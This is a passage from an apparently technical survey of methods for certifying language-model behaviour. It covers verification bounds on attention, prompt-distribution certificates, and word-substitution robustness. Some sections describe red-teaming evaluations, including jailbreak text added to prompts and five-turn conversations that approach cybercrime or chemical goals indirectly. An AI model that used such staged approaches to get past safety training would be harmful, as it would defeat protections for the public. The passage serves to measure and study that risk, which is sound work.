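Solvers for scheduling and routing problems use branch-and-bound on sets as large as the set of possible prompts, and often finish quickly because their bounds rule out almost everything near the top of the tree. The same could happen for a language model if the property depended on only a few positions and the verifier could prove that the rest don't matter. There is little reason to expect this with present bounds on attention. The model would have to ignore most of its prompt, and the verifier would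 have to prove that it does over boxes that span much of the embedding space.

The claim may also be false for some of the prompts. Most sequences of eight arbitrary tokens are gibberish, and few useful properties hold for all of them. A search for a proof then ends with a counterexample, which reveals little about the prompts that users send. For a prompt distribution, one could stop the search at any time and add up the probabilities of the nodes proved so far. The sum is a lower bound on the share of prompts for which the property holds. *BEAVER* computes a similar bound, but over a model's possible responses to one prompt. For prompts, the sum would stay near zero unless the search could certify some nodes that have substantial probability.

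### The cost of checking every prompt

If no node with more than one prompt gets a positive bound, branch-and-bound turns into a slow way of checking every prompt separately. For small sets, direct enumeration is still practical. Zhang and colleagues report about 0.7 seconds per certificate for BERT-tiny's output. For GPT-2 small the figure is about 18 seconds, and this covers only the 20 most likely next tokens. With these times, and with BERT-tiny's vocabulary in both columns for simplicity, certifying a ball around each prompt would take:

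| Set of prompts | Number of prompts | At 0.7 seconds each | At 18 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with 3 slots of 20 options | 8,000 | 1.6 hours | 1.7 days |
| One free position | 30,522 | 5.9 hours | 6.4 days |
| Template with 5 slots of 20 options | 3.2 million | 26 days | 1.8 years |
| Two free positions | 930 million | 21 years | 530 years |
| Eight free positions | $7.5 \times 10^{35}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{28}$ years | $4.3 \times 10^{29}$ years |

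These times are for a single machine. The work divides easily, so a hundred machines would finish the five-slot template in about six hours at the lower figure. But each further slot multiplies the total by 20, and larger models are slower. For GPT-2 medium, certifying which token gets the most attention in one layer took about 2,700 seconds per input. At that rate, the five-slot template would take over 270 years on one machine.

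Running the model once on each prompt is enough to check a claim about prompts alone. If a run takes a millisecond, checking every prompt from the five-slot template takes less than an hour. These certificates are worth computing only if small changes to the embeddings also matter.

Enumeration is therefore feasible when the complete list of prompts is short enough to run, as with a form that has a few drop-down fields or a fixed question with one word left open. It then gives the strongest possible result, the exact share of prompts that pass, under any probabilities assigned to them. It stops being feasible at around two or three free positions, and users who type freely have far more than that.

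### Tighter bounds on attention

Tighter bounds would let the search discard nodes earlier, and several papers from 2026 tighten the bounds on attention. They address different causes of looseness, and some help more than others with token choices.

On selected small attention blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's method, which uses an exact softmax step, took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, while a branch-and-bound verifier took 268 to 395 seconds. They report that their certificates matched or beat the verifier's. The gains are smaller when other layers follow the attention. On a full transformer block that classifies pictures of clothing, the certified share rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at a perturbation of 0.02 per pixel.

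For token subsets, the main problem is the width of the score intervals. Suppose a head attends to two keys with values 1 and −1, and each score can lie anywhere between $-w$ and $w$. The exact minimum of the head's output is $-\tanh(w)$. For $w = 0.1$ this is about −0.1, which is informative. For $w = 3$ it is about −0.995, almost the lowest value that any attention pattern could produce. Boxes around many tokens may well produce intervals this wide, and an exact softmax step can't help with them.

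Longer inputs are also harder to certify. In a test on synthetic attention problems, the exact method certified 18.0% of cases with 4 keys, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. Part of this decline may occur because the longer cases are less robust, since the average margin left after the strongest attack also fell, from 0.25 with 4 keys to 0.01 with 128.

Liu and colleagues instead tighten the bounds on the products of queries and keys by blending the two planes that bound each product from below. Taking the larger plane at every point would be tighter than using either alone. If both factors range over $[-1, 1]$, it reduces the worst error from 4 to 1. But a verifier that carried both planes through every product would have to handle exponentially many combinations. They rewrite the larger of two planes $A$ and $B$ as $A + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - A)$ and apply the standard linear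 bounds for ReLUs. They built one version with an optimiser and a faster one in which a simple rule picks one plane for each product. They tested both on 1,400 verification tasks with sentiment classifiers, and the optimiser gave the clearest gains in precision. The method removes part of the looseness in the bounds at a given box size, but the error still grows with the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges, so boxes around dissimilar tokens remain hard.

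Ataei's results apply most directly to tokens, and one of them is encouraging. For a single attention head, Ataei proves that an algorithm can find the exact worst case over listed token substitutions efficiently, even though the number of combinations is exponential. The head's output in a chosen direction is a ratio,

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the token at position $j$ and $h_j$ is its value. The ratio exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$ is positive. With the query token fixed, each term in this sum depends on one position only. The best choice at each position can therefore be made separately, and a numerical search finds the largest $\lambda$ that the head can reach.

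For example, suppose position A can hold a token with weight $e^s = 1$ and value 4, or one with weight 3 and value 3. Position B can hold a token with weight 1 and value 0, or one with weight 2 and value 1. At $\lambda = 2.25$, the largest terms are $3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$ at A and $1 \times (-2.25) = -2.25$ at B. They sum to zero, so 2.25 is the exact maximum. Checking all four combinations confirms this, but the algorithm does not need to check any of them.

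If the query token can vary too, one repeats the calculation for each candidate query. A template with five slots of 20 options each, where one slot is the query, then requires computing 1,600 scores instead of checking 3.2 million prompts. Eight free positions require about 6.5 billion scores instead of $7.5 \times 10^{35}$ prompts. Ataei concludes that discreteness is not the source of the difficulty. Enclosing the tokens in boxes can even make the problem harder, because the NP-hardness result for a varying query applies to boxes. In that setting, once the scores can move by a constant amount (a range between 1.12 and 2 is enough), no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

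The exact method works only when each position's vector can be chosen independently, which is no longer true after the first attention layer. In the second layer, a position's vector is a mixture of the tokens at all the positions it attended to. In the five-slot template, that vector could take up to 3.2 million different values, and the same five choices determine the vectors at every other position, so the sum can no longer be maximized one position at a time. Even within the first layer, different heads may reach their worst cases on different prompts, so adding their separate maxima gives a valid but usually loose bound on their total effect.

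Ataei also proposes branching over attention scores. The search halves the interval of one key's score, bounds each half with a semidefinite relaxation (a convex problem that keeps track of how pairs of quantities vary together), and discards a half if it contains no input. It uses a formula to predict which key is most worth splitting. Splitting scores narrows the softmax's inputs directly, which splitting tokens alone does not. But when the query varies, the guaranteed error does not fall to zero, because splitting scores does not reduce the part that comes from the query and the key changing together. That part grows with the product of the two tokens' radii, so for wide token boxes the search would have to split the tokens as well.

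Each bound is also slow to compute. For heads in GPT-2 small with a varying query, one relaxation took a median of 22 seconds at position 4 in the text and 382 seconds at position 12. A search with 100 nodes at position 12 would take about 10 hours for one head. With the query fixed, the exact solver took 0.13 seconds. On GPT-2's heads, the relaxation was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bound propagation for continuous perturbations of each head's input vectors.

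Telling a loose verifier from a fragile model requires test cases with a known answer. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed networks that are robust by design and tested five verifiers on them. One construction uses pairs of neurons such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x + 0.1)$. The larger of the two is always at least 0.1, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds only that each is at least 0. Another construction uses attention modules in which the most-attended token provably stays the same and the output cannot change enough to alter the class.

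The tests exposed an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. These errors matter for a search over tokens because it would combine the results of a huge number of verifier calls, and a single false positive bound would invalidate the proof. The tests use norm balls around one input, so they don't measure how verifiers handle sets of tokens. They help developers find loose bounds and errors, but they don't reduce the number of cases.

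### Deciding the question for every token sequence

Complexity theory partly answers whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the search. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts any token sequence. Verification reduces to this question, because one can prove that a model never misbehaves by combining it with a check for misbehaviour and showing that the combination accepts nothing.

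Sälzer and colleagues prove that if sequences can have any length, no algorithm can decide for every transformer in the class they consider whether it accepts at least one sequence. The proof uses tiling puzzles, whose rules state which tiles may lie next to each other. No algorithm can decide in general whether the rules allow a complete staircase-shaped arrangement with a given first and last tile. For any such puzzle, the proof constructs a four-layer transformer that reads an arrangement as a sequence of tokens. The first two layers work out the row and column of each tile, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth collects the results. The transformer accepts exactly the valid arrangements, so deciding whether it accepts any sequence would solve the puzzle.

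Real models have a maximum input length, so the question is decidable by trying every sequence, but it remains hard. The problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against the length limit itself, as is deciding robustness for plain ReLU networks. When running time is measured against the number of digits needed to write the limit, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that provably contains problems with no efficient solution.

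Real models also use numbers of limited precision. Sälzer and colleagues show that with a fixed number of bits, the question is decidable even without a length limit, because any transformer that accepts some sequence also accepts one of at most exponential length. But the question is still NEXPTIME-hard if the model may use arbitrary positional encodings. If the number of bits can grow logarithmically with input length, the question becomes undecidable again.

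These theorems assume models that differ from those used in practice. The hardness proofs use hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for softmax. The constructed models also pass each attention score through a small neural network, which GPT-2 doesn't do. Finally, they are encoders, and the proof relies on tokens being able to attend to later ones. The results carry over to models that combine an encoder with a decoder, but a model like GPT-2, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, would need a separate argument.

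The theorems are also worst-case results. A transformer built to encode a puzzle may be much harder to analyse than one trained on text, and the theorems don't rule out a method that succeeds on most trained models and returns "unknown" on the rest. They also apply only to deciding whether any failing sequence exists. They don't cover the weaker claim that failures are rare among the prompts users are likely to send, which may be enough for a developer.

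## Choosing the prompt distribution and the claim to certify

A developer who can't prove a property for every token sequence has to decide which prompts matter and how much failure to tolerate. The developer expresses the first decision as a prompt distribution $D$, which gives each prompt a probability of being drawn, and includes the tolerance for failure in the claim. Both decisions come before choosing a verification method, because a method that supports one kind of claim may be useless for another.

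### Four claims

Language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can produce a good response one time and a bad one the next. An oracle is the fixed test that decides whether a response satisfies the property. It may be a string match or a second model that looks for dangerous instructions. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the oracle rejects the model's response to prompt $x$, and let $\tau$ be the highest failure probability the developer accepts on a single prompt. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1 and $\tau$ can be 0.

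| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Every prompt | $q(x) \le \tau$ for all $x \in S$ |
| Every edit | $q(x') \le \tau$ for all $x \in S$ and all $x' \in E(x)$ |
| Share | $\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,q(x) \le \tau\,] \ge 1 - \alpha$ |
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,q(x)\,] \le \beta$ |

Here $S$ is a set of prompts, and $E(x)$ contains $x$ and every version of it that can be made with the permitted edits, such as swapping one word for a synonym.

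The every-edit claim is the strongest. It implies the every-prompt claim on the same set, because $x$ belongs to $E(x)$. The every-prompt claim implies the share claim with $\alpha = 0$, for any distribution that draws prompts only from $S$.

Neither the share claim nor the average claim is always stronger, but each limits the other. If a share $1 - \alpha$ of prompts fail with probability at most $\tau$, the average failure rate is at most $(1 - \alpha)\tau + \alpha$, even if the rest always fail. Conversely, if the average is at most $\beta$, Markov's inequality implies that at most a share $\beta / \tau$ of prompts fail with probability above $\tau$. For example, if the average failure rate is 1%, at most 10% of prompts can fail more than one time in ten. For a model with fixed responses and $\tau = 0$, the two claims coincide, because the average of $q$ is the share of prompts that fail.

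A low average can hide a kind of prompt that always fails. Suppose 99% of the prompts to a chatbot are in English and 1% are in Welsh, and compare two models:

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Welsh | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Average | | 1% | 1% |

Both models satisfy the average claim with $\beta = 1\%$. But Welsh speakers never get a usable answer from model A, while with model B a second attempt works 99% of the time. The share claim separates the models, though which one looks better depends on $\tau$. At $\tau = 5\%$, model A passes on 99% of prompts and model B on all of them. At $\tau = 0.5\%$, model A still passes on 99% and model B on none. To rule out model A's behaviour, the average claim needs $\beta$ below 1% and the share claim needs $\alpha$ below 1%. It is more direct to certify Welsh prompts separately,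 as their own distribution.

### One perturbation per prompt or one for all

If an attacker can also perturb the prompt, the claim has to specify whether the attacker chooses the perturbation before or after seeing it. Let $c(x, \delta)$ be 1 if the model handles prompt $x$ correctly under perturbation $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta} c(x, \delta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[c(x, \delta)\big].$$

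The left side uses the worst perturbation for each prompt, while the right side applies one perturbation to all prompts. The gap can be large. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the first fails only under $\delta_1$ and the second only under $\delta_2$. An attacker who tailors the perturbation to the prompt always succeeds, but one who must use the same perturbation for both succeeds half the time.

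For text, the left side describes someone who rewords each request until it works, and the right side describes a fixed string that circulates online, which people paste in front of any request. A certificate for tailored perturbations is also valid for shared ones, but it may overstate the risk they pose.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, present what they describe as the first certification method for the shared case, using image classifiers. Linear bound propagation normally ends by substituting the worst perturbation for each image. They stop one step earlier, which leaves a lower bound on each margin as a function of the perturbation:

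$$m_{ij}(\delta) \ge a_{ij} \cdot \delta + b_{ij}$$

for image $i$ and wrong class $j$. An integer-programming solver then looks for the single $\delta$ under which the fewest images keep a positive bound. The number of integer variables depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network, so the problem stays manageable. The certified shares on batches of 100 random images, averaged over three runs, include:

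| Classifier | Largest change per pixel | Tailored perturbations | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| Digits, four-layer network | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| Digits, large network | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Photographs, ResNet-2B | 1/255 | 43.3% | 46.3% |

The large network shows that sharing the perturbation doesn't help when the underlying bounds are too loose.

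These shares describe only the images in the batch. Extending them to the whole population takes some care, because the solver picks $\delta$ after seeing the batch, so the batch is not an independent test of that $\delta$. The proof gets around this by considering $\delta^*$, the perturbation that does the most damage across the population. Since $\delta^*$ does not depend on the batch, the share of the batch certified under $\delta^*$ is an ordinary sample average. With probability at least $1 - \xi$, it exceeds the corresponding population share by at most some margin $t$. The solver's minimum can't be higher than this sample average. Write $U(\delta)$ for the share of the population that the model classifies correctly under $\delta$, and $\hat{V}(\delta)$ for the certified share of the batch. Then, with the same probability,

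$$U(\delta) \ge U(\delta^*) \ge \hat{V}(\delta^*) - t \ge \min_{\delta'} \hat{V}(\delta') - t \quad \text{for every permitted } \delta.$$

At 90% confidence, $t$ is about 11.5 percentage points with 100 images and 3.5 with 1,000. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 images to show, with 90% confidence, that the four-layer network's accuracy at 6/255 exceeds 84.73% under any shared perturbation.

This argument doesn't depend on the inputs being images, so it would also work for independently drawn prompts. The linear bounds are harder to extend. Prompts of different lengths have no common embedding perturbation, although one could add the same few perturbed positions in front of every prompt. One would then have to propagate the bounds through attention, where they are often loose.

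### Writing the distribution as a program

"Questions that patients ask about drugs" does not define a prompt distribution, because two people asked to sample from it would draw different prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for writing such distributions precisely. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and edges carry text. One of their examples uses PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph with over 100,000 nodes and about 4 million relations:

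1. Draw a drug.
2. Draw a disease that the drug treats.
3. Draw a second disease for which the drug is unsafe.
4. Insert the names of the two diseases into a question that asks for the drug.
5. Send the prompt to the model and apply the oracle to the response.

The program repeats this a stated number of times and passes the results to a statistical method, usually the Clopper-Pearson interval, which turns a count of successes into a range for the unknown success probability.

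The program also sets the weight of each option at each draw, which affects the result. Suppose one drug treats a single disease, another treats fifty, and each is unsafe for one other disease. If every draw gives its options equal weight, the only question about the first drug is fifty times as likely as each question about the second.

The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos therefore starts every run from the same program state with fresh random numbers. It also requires that external tools keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test. A judge model that retains earlier conversations could make the samples dependent, and a provider that updates its model halfway through could change the distribution. The user has to ensure that these requirements are met, because the language can't check how an external service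 works internally.

In a new application, the programs draw simulated road scenes and prompt vision-language models (which take both images and text) with questions about them. Each interval below bounds the probability of a correct answer with 95% confidence, based on 200 scenes.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
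| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Must the vehicle stop? | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result on right turns in the rain a critical safety risk, but that description depends on how the oracle scores answers. The road is always clear in these scenes, so the oracle counts every "no" as a failure. In the paper's example, Qwen2-VL's answer advises against the turn because visibility is poor. Both models do better in rain on the question about stopping, where the right answer depends on whether there is a barrier ahead. One possible explanation is that rain makes their answers more cautious in general. The distribution leaves out real photographs, other weather, and other ways of asking each question.

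Another Lumos program supports a claim about the average over both prompts and responses. It adds random jailbreak text, meant to get around a model's safety training, to ten prompts based on Enron emails. For each resulting prompt, *BEAVER* bounds the probability that the model keeps an email address private, and Lumos combines the bounds from 50 prompts. Across the ten base prompts, the average bounds are 0.52–0.76 for Qwen-3 4B and 0.39–0.90 for Llama 3.2 3B. The upper bound of 0.76 means that Qwen-3 4B has, on average, at least a 24% chance of revealing an address.

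Yet sampling one response per prompt with the models' default settings for choosing tokens gave an interval of 0.94–0.99 for keeping the address private, for both models. The results are consistent because *BEAVER*'s bounds cover all possible responses, while the sampled responses reflect only the default settings. A claim about average behavior therefore has to specify how the model generates responses as well as where the prompts come from.

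### Questions from a knowledge graph

Knowledge graphs can also be used to generate tests of whether a model can answer questions from text in its prompt. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) describe a way to sample such tests in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, the preprint of *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). For general knowledge they use Wikidata5m, a graph of about five million Wikipedia subjects. Each distribution has a fixed starting subject, from which they sample a path of two to five subjects through the graph. The question gives the first subject and the relations along the path, and the model must name the last subject. The prompt also contains a summary of each subject on the path and a list of possible answers, so a string match can serve as the oracle.

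A harder version shuffles the summaries and adds distractors, which are summaries of wrong subjects that a reader could reach by following the right kind of relation. The sampler favours distractors close to the answer, which Chaudhary and colleagues expected to be more confusing. For medical questions, they use PrimeKG and instead fix the relations and vary the drugs and diseases.

The preprint reports certificates for 50 starting subjects from Wikidata5m and nine types of medical question, using 250 prompts for each. It also reports a conventional benchmark of 50 fixed questions per distribution, without shuffling or distractors. The intervals below give the average lower and upper 95% bounds across the distributions.

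| Model | Wikidata5m, fixed questions | Wikidata5m, no distractors | Wikidata5m, distractors | PrimeKG, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.61 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.39–0.52 |

On Wikidata5m, the benchmark score falls inside the interval computed without distractors for all 13 model versions tested. A conventional benchmark would therefore have given similar average scores, although without a guarantee. The new information comes mainly from the distractors, and therefore from the choice of distribution. Averaging over 50 starting subjects also has the same problem as the Welsh prompts, because a model could fail most questions about one subject with little effect on the average.

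The starting subjects all come from well-connected parts of the graph, so the results may not carry over to obscure subjects. The sampler also leaves out questions that the supplied text can't answer, where the right response is "I don't know". Every question comes with a list of options, so the certificate does not cover questions that users ask in their own words without one.

### Conversations as paths through a graph

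A conversation can be harmful even if no single question in it looks dangerous. In *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify the probability that a model gives a catastrophic response at some point in a conversation of five questions. They took 68 harmful goals from an existing benchmark, 28 chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 questions that approach it indirectly, for example through the life of a relevant historical figure. A graph links questions that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates.

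They compared four ways of drawing a conversation:

- **Random:** the five questions are unrelated draws, each with a 20% chance of jailbreak text in front of it.
- **Path:** each question is a neighbour of the one before it in the graph.
- **Targeted path:** the conversation must also end on a question close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** the next question tends to be closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal.

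For each goal and method, they drew 50 conversations and used GPT-4o as the oracle. The table gives the medians, across the cybercrime goals, of the lower and upper 95% bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response.

| Model | Random | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03–0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.20–0.47 | 0.20–0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09–0.31 | 0.23–0.51 | 0.31–0.60 | 0.32–0.61 |
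| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37–0.66 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.43–0.72 | 0.39–0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.47–0.75 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.54–0.81 |

The choice of method changes how the models compare. Llama looks far riskier than gpt-oss with random questions and jailbreaks, but their intervals are almost the same on ordinary paths. Jailbreaks give DeepSeek-R1 its highest figure and Claude Sonnet 4 its lowest, so testing Claude only with jailbreaks would underestimate its risk in connected conversations.

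With the adaptive method, the questions depend on the model's answers, so two models have different conversations. Comparing them is still meaningful, but they are tested with the same strategy rather than the same prompts.

All of these conversations pursue a harmful goal, so the intervals do not estimate how often ordinary users receive catastrophic responses. The intervals also do not cover attackers who write new questions as they go, because even the adaptive method chooses from the 100 prepared questions. Such attackers might well do better. When Wang and colleagues varied the conversation length for one goal, longer conversations gave higher bounds.

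### Who decides the result

One objection to all these certificates is that whoever chooses the prompt distribution decides the result. A company could choose easy prompts and a critic hard ones, and both would get valid certificates for the same model. For Claude Sonnet 4, switching from random questions to targeted paths on the same cybercrime goals moved the interval from 0.03–0.21 to 0.20–0.47.

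If the sampler is published, readers can check the choice of prompt distribution by drawing prompts and judging whether they resemble real use. They can also change the weights and run the test again. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that ordinary test scripts make this difficult because they mix the definition of the test with low-level code. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the same specifications in Lumos and in Python, and the Lumos versions were about half as long. Shorter programs are easier to audit, but an auditor would also need the functions that set the weights, render the images and judge the responses, which are outside the Lumos program.

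A published distribution can still be unrepresentative, and its author may have tried ten samplers and reported only the most favourable. Committing to the sampler before running the test would deal with selective reporting. Publishing a separate interval for each kind of prompt helps with unrepresentativeness, because readers can apply their own weights. For Qwen2-VL's right turns, a reader who expects heavy rain 5% of the time can combine the two intervals into a success probability of 0.74 to 0.84, while a reader who expects it half the time gets 0.41 to 0.49. Both combined intervals hold with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two published intervals has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

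## Enclosing word substitutions and paraphrases in one continuous region

The every-edit claim is closer to an ordinary robustness certificate than the other claims a developer might choose. It requires correct behaviour on a prompt and on every version of it that the permitted edits can produce. If the edits replace words with similar words, a developer can enclose the embeddings of all these versions in one continuous region, so that a single successful run of a standard verifier covers exponentially many prompts.

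### From word lists to boxes

Suppose an attacker may replace the word at position $i$ with any word from a list $S_i$, which also contains the original word. Write $\phi_j(w)$ for entry $j$ of the embedding of word $w$. The smallest box that contains the whole list has the limits

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi_j(w), \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi_j(w).$$

For example, if three interchangeable words have the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.4), the box runs from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second. With three options at each of ten positions, a text has 59,049 versions, but the verifier handles them all as one set of ten boxes.

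A branch-and-bound search over tokens uses the same kind of box, but it starts from large parts of the vocabulary, where the boxes are too wide to be useful. The substitution lists here are short and contain similar words, so the first bound may already be tight enough.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues applied this method to small text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), using interval bound propagation as the verifier. They added interval rules for two operations that text models need, multiplication and softmax. The smallest and largest possible products of two uncertain numbers are among the four products of their limits. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

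Each word's list of substitutes came from its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart, excluding any that were too distant. At test time, a language model removed substitutes that made the text much less likely. Even with such short lists, the median film review in the IMDB dataset has $10^{31}$ versions, and the maximum is $10^{271}$.

Chains of near-synonyms connect words with very different meanings. This rules out the simpler approach of giving all similar words the same embedding so that substitutions cannot affect the model. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and those with their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

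### Training a model to have tight bounds

Interval bounds are too loose to certify models trained in the usual way. Jia and colleagues therefore made the bound part of the training objective. For each training text, the verifier computes an upper limit $u$ on the loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer) over all permitted versions. Training then minimises

$$(1 - \kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u,$$

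where $f$ is the loss on the original text and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the bound. The boxes start as single points and grow to full size during training. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the certified accuracy of a convolutional network by about 5 percentage points.

The table compares this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly substituted versions of each training text. Each cell gives the percentage of test texts on which the model withstood a search for harmful substitutions, followed by the percentage certified. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence.

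| Task and model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM (reads word by word) | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention model | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

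After training on the bound, the two figures are nearly equal, so little of the remaining failure can come from loose bounds. But for the SNLI attention model with data augmentation, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%. Certification is also much faster than the attack. With the convolutional network, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours, and a failed attack did not prove that a review was robust.

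Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the simpler SNLI model. The robust convolutional network reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

The choice of lists also affects how meaningful a certificate is. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from which they drew the lists. Otherwise, a model could have raised its certified accuracy by relying on words that an attacker could never replace. Some permitted substitutes are questionable. In their examples, the attack changed "bad" to "wicked", "worst" to "toughest" and "till" to "unless". Human judges in an earlier study found that texts altered with similar lists kept their labels, but a box covers every combination of substitutes, including many that no one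 has judged.

### Making similar words fit in a small box

A box can be much larger than the set of words it encloses. Suppose two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the model computes the difference between an embedding's two coordinates. The difference is 0 for both words, but the box also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the interval bound runs from −1 to 1. If the verifier draws the box after the model computes the difference for each word, the box is the single point 0.

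Jia and colleagues used this by adding a trainable layer that transforms each word vector separately, and drawing the boxes around its outputs. Training on the bound then encourages the layer to arrange similar words so that they fit a box well. Relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, the layer narrowed the boxes of 78.2% of words with at least one substitute, compared with 54.5% under ordinary training. Without the layer, or with boxes drawn before it, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews, compared with 72.5% in the standard set-up.

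In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested more directly how much the distances between synonyms matter. They replaced standard word vectors with vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The largest gain came with ordinary training and one permitted substitution, where the verifier could certify up to 33.2% more examples. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

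### Limiting the number of substitutions

A box lets every word change at once. If the claim covers only one or two changes in a twenty-word sentence, the box includes a vast number of texts outside the claim. Huang and colleagues therefore used a region that accounts for the number of changes.

Let $x_0$ be the embeddings of the original text, and let $d_1, \dots, d_M$ be the changes made by each possible single substitution. For one permitted change, the region is the convex hull of $x_0$ and the points $x_0 + d_m$, meaning all weighted averages of them. For up to $\delta$ changes, they stretch this region away from $x_0$ by a factor of $\delta$. The result contains every text with $k \le \delta$ substitutions at different positions, because

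$$x_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{k} d_m = \Big(1 - \frac{k}{\delta}\Big) x_0 + \frac{1}{\delta} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \big(x_0 + \delta d_m\big),$$

which is a weighted average of the stretched region's corners. The number of corners is only $M + 1$, however many combinations of changes there are. The verifier passes each corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of every output, and uses intervals from there on.

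Stretching the hull to allow three changes puts its corners three times as far from the original as any actual substitution, and most of them fall outside the box. The stretched hull therefore suits small numbers of changes, while the box is better for claims that allow every word to vary.

Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on short film reviews (SST) and news articles (AG News). In their tests, the edits were either synonym substitutions or typos that replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. They allowed few enough edits that they could run the model on every version of a text and measure robust accuracy exactly. The table shows the percentage of original texts the model classified correctly, followed by the percentage it classified correctly in every version.

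| Training | SST, up to 3 typos | SST, up to 3 synonyms | AG News, up to 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 / 10.3 | 84.8 / 69.8 | 89.5 / 65.1 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 / 13.7 | 85.4 / 71.6 | 88.4 / 72.0 |
| Training against attacks | 79.0 / 25.8 | 85.0 / 74.6 | 90.5 / 81.6 |
| Training on the bound | 74.2 / 73.1 | 81.7 / 76.5 | 87.6 / 87.1 |

Training on the bound helps most with typos in short reviews, where there are many possible edits. It also protects against a misleading test result. The model trained against attacks was correct on 74.9% of these reviews when tested with the same kind of attack, but on only 25.8% when every version was checked. In one version that the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" changed the prediction.

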